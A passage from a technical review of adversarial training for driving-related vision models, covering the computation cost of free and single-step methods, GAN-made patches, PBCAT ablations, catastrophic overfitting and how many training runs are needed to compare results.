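| A tenth of the pixels, anywhere | 6.08 | 0.25 |
| A third of the pixels, anywhere | 9.99 | 0.52 |
| A patch covering a tenth of the car | 2.71 | 0.39 |
| Every pixel, by up to 20% of the full range | 17.10 | 3.46 |

The average error on unaltered scenes rose only from 2.13 to 2.16 metres. Training on attacks that changed every pixel by a limited amount protected the model from the patch almost as well, with a shift of 0.40 metres. The mismatch between training and test attacks therefore made little difference here, although it mattered a lot for stop signs. It did matter when an attack could change a fifth of the pixels by any amount. The shift was then 2.33 metres with that training and 0.34 metres with training on sparse attacks.

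Cheng and colleagues also attached a printed patch to the back of a real car and filmed it in traffic. The original model's depth map had a hole at the patch, and the trained model's did not. This is the most direct test of adversarial training on a road among these studies, but they report only pictures and a video, with no error measurements. They followed the set-up of an earlier attack on undefended models, so the patch was probably not adaptive. Cheng, Han and colleagues (2024) extended the method to indoor scenes and another type of depth model in a longer version of the work, *Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks*. They also asked 100 people to rate the realism of the pasted scenes, and the average score was 7.7 out of 10.

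### Patches made with a GAN

Only one of these results concerns patches made with a GAN. Li and colleagues tested PBCAT against Hu and colleagues' natural-looking patches, which were made by searching a frozen BigGAN. AP50 for people rose from 54.4 with the undefended detector to 86.3 with the trained one, so existing patches lose most of their effect. But those patches had been optimised against the undefended detector, and the test doesn't measure what an attacker could achieve by searching the GAN again against the trained detector. The adaptive AdvPatch result, 77.6, may be a rough guide to that, since a patch that has to look natural is usually weaker than one that doesn't.

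DOA, MAT, PBCAT and the methods of Rao et al. and Cheng et al. all compute their training attacks directly from gradients, without a GAN. *Secure Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) describes the closest driving example of training on generated attacks, *SafeSign*, which defends against patches of light projected onto signs. SafeSign uses a U-Net to generate contaminated signs, then trains a separate model to repair them before classification, leaving the classifier unchanged. It improved average accuracy across three sign-recognition models by 54.8%.

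A generator could reduce the computation needed to produce attacks for training, as Xiao and colleagues suggested, but it would need continued training as the defended model changed. Otherwise the model could learn to resist the patterns the generator produces and remain vulnerable to others, the same problem Metzen and colleagues found with fixed collections of patches.

These experiments also cover only sign classifiers, detectors and depth estimators, not models that output a steering angle, which PhysGAN attacks. The masked objective would apply to steering if $L$ measured the error in the angle over a whole drive-by, with the same sign in every frame. The inner maximisation would then have to solve PhysGAN's problem repeatedly while the steering model trained.

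## Why does this training cost so much computation?

Each update to a model's weights changes which alteration harms it most. Adversarial training therefore runs a new attack at every update, and these attacks take up most of the computing time.

### Counting the passes

A forward pass runs a batch of images through the model and computes the loss. A backward pass then works back through the layers to compute the gradient. Together they make one full pass, and ordinary training needs one full pass per update.

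Each step of the inner maximisation also needs a gradient, for the pixels instead of the weights, so a search with $k$ steps adds $k$ full passes. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, put the total at roughly $k+1$ times the computation of ordinary training. If each step averages its gradient over $N$ random transformations, as EOT does, the multiple becomes

$$1 + kN .$$

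With 10 steps and four samples per step, adversarial training takes 41 times as much computation as ordinary training. The ratio would be the same for a steering model that trains on 20-frame clips of a roadside sign, because ordinary training also has to process all 20 frames.

Measured times roughly fit this count. *A2* (2022) reports that attacks with 1, 10 and 20 steps took 20, 147 and 288 seconds on a large image classifier, so each extra step added about 14 seconds. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Shafahi and colleagues report that ordinary training took 780 minutes and training with a seven-step attack took 5,418, or 6.9 times as long. One likely reason this is a little less than the expected eight is that the attack's backward passes don't need gradients for the weights.

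Most research groups used to lack the computing power for this training on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. Two earlier projects that Shafahi and colleagues cite used 53 and 128 GPUs. Using fewer attack steps during training saves time but weakens the defence. On CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 classes, two-step training took 2,053 minutes and gave 17.1% accuracy under a 20-step attack, while seven-step training took 5,157 minutes and gave 22.8%.

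### Positions and objects multiply the count

Training against patches adds a search for the patch's position, and a street scene may contain many objects that could carry a patch. Li and colleagues estimated how much computation the earlier patch-based methods would need if applied to an object detector. Their formulas use $n$ objects per image, $k$ attack steps, $t$ candidate positions and $p$ candidate patches. AT-LO is their name for the method of Rao and colleagues, which moves the patch during the attack. The last two columns use $n=7$, $k=10$, $t=4$ and $p=5$.

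| Method | Passes per update | Objects attacked one at a time | Objects attacked together |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT-LO | $n\,k\,(1+t)$ | 350 | 50 |
| DOA | $n\,(t+k)$ | 98 | 14 |
| MAT | $n\,(p+1)$ | 42 | 6 |
| PBCAT | $1$ | 1 | 1 |

AT-LO needs the most computation because it tries new positions after every attack step, while DOA chooses the position once and then optimises the pattern. Using four EOT samples per pass would multiply all these numbers by up to four. The increase could be smaller because a method can give each image in a batch a different random transformation without extra computation.

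The factor $n$ comes from attacking one object at a time, which isn't necessary. Patches on different objects occupy different pixels, so one backward pass gives the gradient for all of them. PBCAT does this, and the last column shows what the other methods would need if they did the same. Choosing positions for several patches at once is harder, because a change in the total loss doesn't show which patch caused it.

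The formulas also assume that every pass takes the same amount of computation. Trying a position takes only a forward pass, and a backward pass usually takes about twice as much computation as a forward one. At that ratio, AT-LO's 350 passes take less than half the computation of 350 full passes, each forward and backward. The formula for MAT, on the other hand, counts only one gradient step per update, although Metzen and colleagues describe several.

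PBCAT needs only a single pass because its search is weaker, improving the patch by one step per update and relying on repeated updates to strengthen it. Li and colleagues did not train a detector with the other three methods, so the table compares how much computation the methods need but doesn't show how much protection each would give.

Rao and colleagues tested whether the position search is worth the computation it takes. They allowed each of three versions of their training 50 forward passes per attack, so a version that tried more positions had fewer steps to improve the pattern. The table gives the share of images that each trained model got wrong under their strongest attack.

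| Patch position in training | Attack steps | Errors, everyday photographs | Errors, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, then fixed | 50 | 35.7% | 20.0% |
| Moved in one random direction | 25 | 62.8% | 10.4% |
| Moved in the best of four directions | 10 | 56.5% | 23.2% |

On everyday photographs, using the computation budget for extra steps worked much better than using it for a position search. On traffic signs, a position search that took little computation did best, and doubling the steps for randomly placed patches from 25 to 50 raised the error from 16.4% to 20.0%. The budget also gives random placement an advantage because it doesn't count backward passes. The 50-step random version used 50 of these, while the others used 25 and 10. A developer can't assume that the search using the most computation gives the safest model, or that the best choice for one dataset suits another.

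### Free adversarial training

PBCAT gets down to one pass by borrowing a method from Shafahi and colleagues. A backward pass that finds gradients for the weights already goes through almost the whole network, so it takes little extra work to continue to the pixels. Free adversarial training uses both gradients at once:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \tau\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta, y),$$

$$\delta \leftarrow \text{clip}\big(\delta + \epsilon\,\text{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta, y),\; -\epsilon,\; \epsilon\big).$$

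The first line updates the weights $\theta$ as in ordinary training, with learning rate $\tau$. The second changes each pixel of the alteration $\delta$ in the direction that raises the loss, then clips any value that exceeds the limit $\epsilon$.

The alteration gets only one step per pass, which is too weak an attack on its own. The method therefore trains on the same batch $m$ times in a row, and the alteration grows stronger with each repeat. To keep the total work constant, it goes through the dataset $m$ times less often. Each new batch starts with the alteration left over from the previous one.

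On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, the results were:

| Training | Time | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 780 min | 95.0% | 0% |
| Free, 8 repeats | 785 min | 86.0% | 46.3% |
| Seven-step | 5,418 min | 87.3% | 45.5% |

More repeats make the model more accurate under attack but less accurate on clean images. With two repeats, the model classified 91.5% of images correctly when they were clean but only 33.4% under attack. On ImageNet, free training took about two days on four GPUs and produced a model with 40% accuracy under attack.

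The word "free" refers to the extra computation compared with an ordinary training run of the same length. The ordinary run took 13 hours, and faster ways to train an ordinary classifier already existed.

### Fast single-step training

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, returned to the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step. Researchers had dismissed it for training because the resulting models failed against multi-step attacks. The main change was to start from a random alteration instead of the clean image:

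$$\delta_0 \sim \text{Uniform}(-\epsilon,\epsilon), \qquad \delta = \text{clip}\big(\delta_0 + \alpha\,\text{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta_0, y),\; -\epsilon,\; \epsilon\big),$$

with a step size $\alpha$ of $1.25\,\epsilon$. An update takes two full passes, one for the attack and one for the weights. That is twice the cost of free training per update, but the model needs far fewer updates.

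Three methods were timed on one GPU until each reached 45% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. An epoch is one pass through the training images, and the epoch count for free training includes its repeats.

| Training | Epochs | Seconds per epoch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-step | 10 | 104.9 | 17.5 min |
| Free, 8 repeats | 80 | 13.1 | 17.4 min |
| Single-step | 15 | 25.4 | 6.3 min |

The times per epoch are close to the ratio of 1 to 2 to 8 that the pass counts predict. Using fewer attack steps accounts for only a small part of the total time saved. On the same hardware, the original code for seven-step training took 4,966 minutes. A different network, half-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls cut this to 17.5 minutes without weakening the attack. Switching to a single-step attack then made training another 2.8 times faster.

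Wong and colleagues say single-step training is as effective as multi-step training, but this depends on the accuracy required. When they trained for longer, the seven-step method reached 50.7% accuracy under attack in 69 minutes, while the single-step method reached 46.1% in 12 minutes. On ImageNet, the single-step method took 12 hours on four GPUs, compared with 52 hours for free training. Both kept about 43% accuracy under a weaker attack limited to pixel changes of 2 out of 255, but free training classified 64.4% of clean images correctly, compared with 60.9% for the single-step method. Half-precision arithmetic alone would have cut free training from 52 hours to 39.

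Single-step training can also fail suddenly under some settings, so a cheap run may have to be repeated.

### How large are the savings now?

Later papers used different networks and schedules, so their claims about speed were hard to compare. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplemented more than twenty methods and trained each for 100 epochs with the same network and schedule on each dataset. They measured accuracy under AutoAttack, a demanding combination of attacks. The table shows six of the methods. Tiny-ImageNet has larger images and more classes than CIFAR-10.

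| Method | CIFAR-10, time | CIFAR-10, accuracy | Tiny-ImageNet, time | Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step | 7,027 s | 50.5% | 28,573 s | 19.8% |
| LIET | 2,605 s | 50.0% | 11,463 s | 19.9% |
| N-FGSM | 1,941 s | 47.8% | 8,163 s | 18.8% |
| Free | 1,979 s | 44.3% | 8,293 s | 13.5% |
| Single-step, random start | 1,902 s | 43.1% | 8,129 s | 16.3% |
| GradAlign | 5,612 s | 48.0% | 35,944 s | 17.9% |

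Newer methods now clearly outperform the two that started this line of research. LIET, a single-step method from 2025, roughly matches multi-step training and takes about 40% as long. Pan and Yao also co-wrote the LIET paper, but others developed N-FGSM, which comes within three points of multi-step training in under a third of the time. With the schedule held constant, these methods realistically cut training time by a factor of two to four, much less than the headline comparisons from 2020 suggest.

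Some training methods labelled fast don't save time. GradAlign adds a penalty that requires computing extra gradients, and on Tiny-ImageNet it took longer than the multi-step training it was meant to replace. Other methods labelled fast use more memory. FGSM-PGI, which starts each attack from information saved earlier in training, used 18.6 GB of memory on Tiny-ImageNet, four times as much as multi-step training.

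These times cover a single run with settings already chosen. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, argue that many fast methods also need a lot of computation for tuning, which such times leave out. On CIFAR-10, four runs of N-FGSM take longer than one run of multi-step training, so even a short search for good settings can use up the saving. Their method reuses the gradient from each weight update to estimate how curved the loss is, then uses that estimate to set the size of the next attack step. The estimate needs no extra pass, and they use the same settings for every dataset and network.

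### Hours on a real detector

All of these timings come from image classifiers. For detectors, Li and colleagues measured training time on eight RTX 3090 GPUs, comparing PBCAT with AdvOD, the noise-only method:

| Detector | AdvOD | PBCAT | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 34 hours | 44 hours | 29% |
| FCOS | 26 hours | 38 hours | 46% |
| DN-DETR | 32 hours | 48 hours | 50% |

Based on the number of passes alone, training time should barely differ, since PBCAT gets its patch and its noise from the same gradient. Li and colleagues attribute most of the extra time to choosing patch locations, which their program does on the CPU while the GPUs sit idle. Moving that work to the GPUs could shorten training.

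The baseline here is another form of adversarial training. Li and colleagues write that PBCAT takes a comparable amount of computation to standard training, but they don't report how long an ordinary detector takes to train on the same machines. Their claim is plausible if computation is measured by the number of passes through the network, because free training adds none. But it doesn't account for detectors that would normally need fewer than the 48 epochs used here.

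### Costs outside the training run

The hours in the table also leave out pretraining. A detector contains a backbone, a network that extracts features from the image, and developers usually use one already trained on ImageNet. According to Li and colleagues, adversarial training of a detector succeeds only if the backbone has already been adversarially trained. They downloaded a robust version of ResNet-50, a widely used network. They excluded the popular YOLO detectors because no robust versions of their custom backbones were available, and training one was beyond the scope of the project.

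One of their comparisons suggests that the backbone matters a lot. MTD, another method that trains on faint noise, started from an ordinary backbone and scored an AP50 of 1.4 against the clothing attack AdvTexture, while AdvOD started from a robust backbone and scored 30.5. However, the gap was only five points against a second clothing attack, and the two methods may differ in other ways too.

Wong and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 in their 12-hour ImageNet run, so training a robust backbone need not take more computation than training the detector. It is unclear whether a backbone trained with so little computation would protect a detector as well as one trained with more. Once someone has trained a good backbone, many detectors can use it.

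Training with realistic adversarial signs requires more detailed labels than detector training usually does. Standard datasets mark each object with an upright box, which is enough for PBCAT's square patches. Perspective mapping like PhysGAN's needs the sign's four corners in every frame. A thousand 20-frame clips with one sign each would need 80,000 corner positions, although tracking software can supply many of them.

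Printing and photographing the attacks during training would take too long. PBCAT's training set has 118,287 images, and 48 epochs amount to about 5.7 million altered images. At ten seconds per photograph, that would take nearly two years without a break. Developers therefore have to simulate printing and cameras during training and save real prints for the final test. Even then, an adaptive attack needs new prints for each new version of the model.

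### Could a generator replace the search?

A trained generator makes an alteration in one pass through its own network, so it could in principle replace all $k$ steps of the inner maximisation. Lee, Han and Lee (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Trainer*, proposed this for image classifiers. Their generator receives the gradient $\Delta$ of the classifier's probability for the correct label and turns it into an alteration $G(\Delta)$. It trains to minimise

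$$F(x+G(\Delta))_y + c\,\|G(\Delta)\|_2^2 ,$$

where $F(\cdot)_y$ is the probability of the correct label $y$. The second term keeps the alteration small. If its weight $c$ is too low, the generator makes huge changes, and if it is too high, the generator makes none. The classifier trains on clean and altered images with equal weight. There is no discriminator, so this is not GAN training in the usual sense: the generator's opponent is the model under defence.

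Lee and colleagues judged that fully optimising the generator each time the classifier changes would take too much computation. They instead alternate between the two, updating the generator once for every classifier update, reasoning that the generator stays close to optimal if the classifier changes slowly enough.

Even so, the method needs more passes through the classifier than single-step training. Updating the generator takes one full pass to compute $\Delta$ and another to measure the effect of the alteration. Updating the classifier on a new batch takes one pass for $\Delta$, one for the clean images and one for the altered images. The total is five passes, or four if the pass on the clean images also supplies $\Delta$, compared with two for single-step training and eight for seven-step training. In tests on small networks, a classifier trained this way resisted single-step attacks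 better than one trained with the fast gradient sign method, but these results are little evidence of protection against stronger attacks.

Later work also used learned attackers, but in different ways. *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) trains an attacker network alongside the classifier and reports better protection than a conventional gradient-based search, with less computation. *Robustness-via-Synthesis* (2021) aims for more varied alterations, since multi-step attacks tend to produce similar ones. *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) reports that its learned attack was weaker than a multi-step one on two datasets, although the classifier trained with it resisted attacks better on those datasets.

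Other designs keep the gradient steps and use a network to improve them. In *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2021) use a three-layer generator only to choose the starting point for a single-step attack. They report protection comparable to that of multi-step training, with slightly more computation than a random start requires. In *A2*, a network helps construct each step of a multi-step attack, which raised the time per epoch from 920 to 970 seconds. The increase is small because passes through the defended model take most of the time, so a learned attacker saves time only if it reduces the number of passes.

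A generator could do little to reduce the computation further, because free adversarial training already needs only one full pass through the classifier per update. A generator that takes only the image as input, like AdvGAN's, could share the classifier's backward pass, with the gradient continuing through the pixels into the generator. Each update would still need one full pass through the classifier, plus the generator's own computation. Shafahi and colleagues also argue that a generator struggles to cover the full range of possible images on a dataset as varied as ImageNet.

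A generator could save more computation in training against printed patches, because a direct search for a patch may take hundreds of steps. PS-GAN makes a patch far faster than direct optimisation, but only after training against a fixed target model. If retraining the generator took an hour, doing so after each of 10,000 model updates would take more than a year. Updating it slightly each time would be practical, but it might not keep up with changes in the model. MAT's library of stored patches already avoids a search from scratch, with no generator to train. To justify the extra computation, a generator would have to supply stronger or more varied patches than the library does. The generator methods described here do not test this, because they make faint changes to whole images.

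## Why do results depend so heavily on the training settings?

The training times above assume that the developer already knows which settings to use. Good settings are hard to find because GAN training and adversarial training both involve two sides optimizing against each other. Each side's loss changes whenever the other improves, and a small shift in the balance can decide which side wins. Ordinary training lowers a fixed loss, so a slightly worse setting usually gives a slightly worse model.

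### When the discriminator wins too easily

In PS-GAN, the generator learns to make realistic patches partly from the gradient of the discriminator's score. Write that score as $D=\sigma(a)$, where $a$ is the discriminator's raw output and $\sigma$ squeezes it to between 0 and 1. The generator tries to lower $\log(1-D)$ for its own images, and the slope of that term is

$$\frac{d}{da}\log\big(1-\sigma(a)\big) = -\sigma(a) = -D .$$

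If the discriminator scores a generated image at 0.5, the slope has size 0.5. Once it has learned to spot such images and scores them at 0.01, the slope is fifty times smaller. The generator therefore gets almost no guidance on realism when its images are easiest to recognise as generated.

The attack loss, by contrast, gets steeper as the attack succeeds, because the slope of $\log P_f(y\mid\tilde{x})$ with respect to the target model's raw score for the correct label is $1-P_f(y\mid\tilde{x})$, which approaches 1. If the discriminator is too strong, the attack loss therefore dominates, and only the penalty for departing from the seed patch still constrains the pattern. The number of updates for each network therefore matters. Liu and colleagues describe $k$ discriminator updates for each generator update in their paper, but one of each in their supplement.

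Another failure is mode collapse, in which the generator produces nearly the same image whatever its input, because a single image can be enough to fool the discriminator. The attack loss can make this worse by favouring whichever pattern harms the target model most. Mode collapse would matter little for PhysGAN, which only has to produce one sign, but it would make the generator much less useful to a defender who wants varied attacks to train on. TSEP-Attack, which has a generator but no discriminator, adds random noise to the generator's input to get different patches for the same sign. But its loss has no term that rewards variety, so the generator could learn to produce the same patch for a sign whatever the noise.

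The two losses can also pull in opposite directions. Let $g_{GAN}$ and $g_{adv}$ be their gradients with respect to the generator's weights. Leaving the seed penalty aside, a small step of size $\eta$ that lowers the combined loss changes the attack loss by about

$$-\eta\,\big(\gamma\,\|g_{adv}\|^2 + g_{adv}\cdot g_{GAN}\big).$$

If the gradients oppose each other strongly enough, the second term is negative and outweighs the first. The step then makes the patch more realistic but weakens the attack, and a later step may undo it.

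The PS-GAN supplement lists several measures against such instability. A gradient penalty keeps the discriminator's slope with respect to the image close to 1, so the generator still receives a usable gradient. Normalisation layers keep the networks' internal values in a steady range, and leaky activation functions let some gradient through where ordinary ones would block it. The learning rate starts at 0.0002 and falls by 10% every 900 steps, to about 35% of its initial value after 9,000 steps, which reduces swings late in training.

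These measures seem to have worked. Liu and colleagues report that PS-GAN's results settled after about 200 epochs, while results from the two methods that optimise pixels directly kept fluctuating sharply. But they did not test each measure separately, so it is unclear which ones a new attack would need. The exact loss is also unclear, because the gradient penalty comes from a type of GAN whose discriminator normally has no sigmoid, yet PS-GAN's discriminator has one.

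### Natural but harmless, or effective but conspicuous

In PS-GAN's objective, $\lambda$ weights the penalty for departing from the seed patch, a doodle, and $\gamma$ weights the attack loss. Raising $\lambda$ keeps the doodle recognisable but eventually makes it harmless. The attack gets stronger as $\gamma$ rises, but the patch also becomes more conspicuous. A modest distortion of the doodle already produces most of the effect, so a small error in the weights near the harmless end could turn almost no attack into a strong one.

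Liu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 1 and $\lambda$ to between 0.002 and 0.005, but the effect of these weights depends on the size of the losses they multiply. A PS-GAN patch has 16×16 pixels with three colour values each, or 768 numbers. If each changes by 0.1, the penalty as written in the paper is $0.1\sqrt{768}\approx 2.8$, which the larger $\lambda$ reduces to 0.014. By comparison, lowering the model's probability for the correct label from 90% to 10% changes the attack loss by 2.2. If the patch were twice as wide and tall, the same change to each number would double the penalty at the same $\lambda$.

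Ji and colleagues argue that no fixed weight suits the whole of training. If the texture penalties are strong from the start, the attack loss can hardly fall, and if they are weak at the end, the patch stands out. TSEP-Attack therefore brings them in gradually over the first 600 steps and multiplies them by a gate,

$$g(\Delta E) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\tau-\Delta E)}},$$

where $\Delta E$ is the colour difference between the patch and its surroundings. With $k=4$ and $\tau=12$, the gate is almost closed at a difference of 14 and almost fully open at 10. This solves one problem by adding more settings, including the gate's threshold and steepness and the length of each warm-up. The paper's ablations cover the patch's width and strength, not these choices.

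Their still untested argument that a fixed patch shape makes GAN training harder rests on the same balance. An attack that can move its patch can search for a place where a small distortion is enough, as PS-GAN does. TSEP-Attack's patch has to stay on the sign's rim, so the attack can get stronger only by changing the pattern, which a discriminator would penalise.

### How PBCAT's settings change its protection

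Adversarial training requires a similar balance, because the training attack must be strong enough to teach the model something but not so strong that it hides the object. PBCAT divides each patch into sub-patches and trains on the half with the largest gradients, plus faint noise. Li and colleagues changed these choices one at a time. The table gives AP50 for people under the patch attack AdvPatch and the two clothing attacks. The full method uses 64 sub-patches.

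| Version | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Full PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |
| Square patch only, no noise | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Square patch and noise, no sub-patches | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Random half of the sub-patches | 59.0 | 14.2 | 47.0 |
| Top 30% of sub-patches | 51.3 | 43.7 | 52.6 |
| Top 70% of sub-patches | 63.0 | 19.0 | 43.7 |
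| Each pixel as a sub-patch | 67.4 | 20.4 | 59.4 |
| 16 sub-patches | 78.3 | 50.8 | 46.2 |
| 16 sub-patches, patch 1.5 times as wide | 80.4 | 49.1 | 38.5 |
| 16 sub-patches, patch twice as wide | 63.4 | 24.6 | 43.6 |

Training on patches alone gave no protection, even against a patch attack. Adding faint noise produced most of the gain against AdvPatch, while selecting sub-patches by gradient mattered most against the clothing attacks. Keeping 70% of the sub-patches instead of 50% removed two thirds of the protection against AdvTexture, although either value would seem reasonable to someone setting up a new detector.

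The widest patch probably did badly because it hides too much of the object. PBCAT sets a patch's width as a fraction of the diagonal of the object's box. In a square box, the normal patch covers 16% of the area, and doubling its width raises that to 64%. Even with half of its sub-patches left out, the wider patch alters about a third of the box.

No single setting is best against all three attacks. Of the three ways of dividing the normal patch, 16 sub-patches did best against AdvPatch, 64 against AdvTexture and single pixels against AdvCaT. The ablations use the same attacks as the main comparison, so if Li and colleagues used them to choose the settings, the main results somewhat overstate how well PBCAT resists attacks it has not faced. They also changed the settings between detectors, halving the limit on the patch's pixel changes and using a smaller patch for FCOS and DN-DETR.

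The paper reports no repeated runs. It gives two scores for the full method against AdvTexture, 60.2 and 63.3. If that gap reflects ordinary variation between runs, the falls to about 20 are still far too large to be chance, but the difference between 77.6 and 78.3 is too small to interpret.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step adversarial training can fail more abruptly. Partway through a normal-looking run, the model loses nearly all its resistance to multi-step attacks while still resisting the single-step attack used in training. Wong, Rice and Kolter described this failure in 2020, in the paper that made single-step training popular. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, give an example in which attacks could change pixels by up to 16 out of 255. The final model correctly classified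 80.8% of clean images and 76.6% under the single-step attack, but none under a ten-step attack. An earlier version of the same model had scored 26.0% under the ten-step attack.

The random starting point that Wong and colleagues introduced makes this failure less common but doesn't rule it out. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, three runs of single-step training with a random start averaged 43.1% accuracy under attack, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points. Another fast method, ELLE, averaged 32.5% with a standard deviation of 25.3 points, roughly what two runs near 47% and one near 3% would give.

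Three papers from 2026 offer different explanations. Teymourian and colleagues point to the fixed size of the attack step. A single-step attack tests the model at only one distance from each image, so the model can learn to be right at that distance and wrong closer in. Multi-step attacks find these closer errors. One collapsed model did badly against single steps of 2/255 but well against steps of 6/255. The group's method, SORA, varies the step size to address this problem.

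Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked a model's weights during catastrophic overfitting. Within 100 batches, accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. A running average of the weights kept 44–46% accuracy under attack. Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but robustness fell by 69–77%. Minimizing the training loss therefore does almost nothing to move the weights back.

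Zhao and colleagues compare the failure to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model give a chosen answer. They argue that the single-step alterations begin to carry a pattern that reveals the correct class, and the model learns to read that pattern through a separate pathway. They prevent this by penalising weights far from their layer's average.

These explanations could all describe the same event, since a drift in the weights could create the separate pathway and distort the loss around each image. The remedies have not been compared under the same conditions, and they add sensitive settings of their own. Pan resets the weights to their running average when robustness on held-out images drops too far below its best value. With a threshold of 8 percentage points, one run finished at 50.6% accuracy under attack. With a threshold of 10, the same run reset one epoch later and finished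 at 7.9%. The underlying method also penalises differences between the model's outputs for clean and altered images. One of these penalties worked at a weight of 4 on CIFAR-10 but reduced accuracy under attack to 11.2% on the harder CIFAR-100, where a weight of 1.25 gave 27.2% after some retuning.

Settings that work on one dataset can fail on another, even when a method looks reliable. N-FGSM is one of the better fast methods on standard photographs, but on PathMNIST, a set of medical images, it kept only 1.9% accuracy under attack, while SORA kept 35.5%. Teymourian and colleagues searched for better settings for the older methods, but found none that worked on PathMNIST without doing much worse on other datasets.

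Developers can detect the failure early by comparing the gradient used to make the attack with the gradient at the altered image, which takes almost no extra computation. These gradients normally point in similar directions. In one run, they began to diverge about 50 batches before the two accuracies visibly separated. Checking the model only against the training attack would miss the failure.

All these experiments use faint changes to whole images. Li and colleagues also describe "training collapse" with large patches, but they mean slow learning and poor protection, not this sudden loss. It is still unknown whether patch-based training can fail in the same way.

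### Robust overfitting and weight decay

Multi-step training usually avoids the sudden failure but has a slower one called robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack keeps improving on the training images but peaks and then declines on new ones. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) credits the finding to Rice and colleagues in 2020, and shows that the decline is mild when the attack can change the image by up to 2 out of 255 and more severe when the limit is 8. This suggests that robust overfitting may also be a problem when training against bold patches, although the experiment did not include any.

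*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) suggests that the cause is the model memorising noise in the training images. The model still classifies clean images correctly, but some test images end up much closer to being misclassified. A related decline appears in large models that link images and text. *Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) adapted one by training only its prompts, and found a growing gap between familiar and new classes at learning rates from 0.001 to 0.004 and over 50 to 200 epochs. The size of the gap varied, but none of these settings removed it.

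Common remedies are more varied training images, penalties that favour flatter regions of the loss, and stopping training when accuracy under attack peaks. Averaging the weights can also make a large difference. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, multi-step training on CIFAR-10 reached 50.5% accuracy under attack with averaging and 44.3% without it. That gap is larger than the differences between most of the leading fast methods, so a new method can look impressive because its baseline lacks averaging.

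To stop at the peak, a developer has to attack held-out images throughout training. On CIFAR-10, a ten-step attack on 1,000 images adds about a tenth to the computation of a single-step epoch. Attacking detectors can take far more computation. In one of their final tests, Li and colleagues run a 200-step patch attack on 5,000 images. This takes a million passes, as much computation as eight epochs of PBCAT training. For checks during training, a developer would need a smaller sample or a weaker attack, and either makes the peak harder to find.

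Weight decay is an easily overlooked setting that affects how far a model can overfit. At each update it shrinks every weight slightly:

$$\theta \leftarrow (1-\tau\omega)\,\theta - \tau\,\nabla_\theta L .$$

Here $\tau$ is the learning rate and $\omega$ is the strength of the decay. Too little decay leaves the model freer to memorise the training attacks, and too much stops it from learning them. The best value can depend on the attack, the network and the length of training. Because $\tau$ and $\omega$ appear as a product, changing the learning rate also changes the decay.

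We can learn little from recent comparisons about how much weight decay matters, because Pan and Yao use $\omega = 5\times10^{-4}$ for every method, as do Teymourian and colleagues by default. Using one value keeps this setting equal across methods, but the value may suit some better than others. It also does not prevent catastrophic overfitting. When Pan used the benchmark's settings, plain single-step training still collapsed with all three random seeds.

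### What tuning costs

Trying three values for each of three settings gives $3^3 = 27$ combinations, each needing a full training run. At PBCAT's 44 hours per run for Faster R-CNN, that takes 1,188 hours, or about 50 days on eight GPUs. A fourth setting with three values would triple the time to about 150 days. Repeating each of the original 27 combinations with five random seeds would take about eight months.

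Changing one setting at a time takes much less time. The PBCAT table covers ten trained versions, or about 18 days at the same 44 hours each. But this approach can miss combinations that work well together. The patch that was 1.5 times as wide gave the best score against AdvPatch, but Li and colleagues tested it only with 16 sub-patches, so its effect with 64 is unknown. Short trial runs also save time, but they can miss late failures. In Pan's experiments with plain single-step training, the model failed at epochs 19 to 21, so a ten-epoch trial would have missed the failure.

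### How many runs would be enough?

The number of runs depends on how much results vary between seeds. If $s$ is the standard deviation between runs and $d$ the difference a researcher wants to detect, a standard approximation for the number of runs of each version is

$$n \approx \frac{16\,s^2}{d^2},$$

which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. With $s=0.2$ points, typical of stable methods on CIFAR-10, three runs can reveal a difference of half a point. With $s=5.3$, as for single-step training with a random start, detecting a difference of two points would take more than 100 runs. For PBCAT, $s$ is unknown. If it were three points, two runs of each version would probably reveal a ten-point difference, but a three-point difference would need 16.

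Error bars should also reflect the limited number of test images. The clothing attacks on PBCAT used 130 test backgrounds. If AP50 behaved like a simple success rate, a score of 60% on 130 images would have a standard error of about 4.3 points. Testing two models on the same images makes the comparison more precise, but doesn't show how either would perform in new scenes. The attack also needs several random starts, because one unlucky start can make a defence look stronger than it is.

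For methods that sometimes collapse, an average with an error bar is misleading because hardly any run lands near the average. Two of four runs of Pan's method without the reset failed, so the four runs averaged 29.1%, although the two successful ones scored about 50.7%. Listing every run and the share that failed would be more useful. With the reset, none of four runs failed, but that is weak evidence that the method rarely fails. If each run fails with probability $p$, the chance of four successes is $(1-p)^4$, which is still 5% when $p$ is 53%. It would take 59 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in twenty fails.
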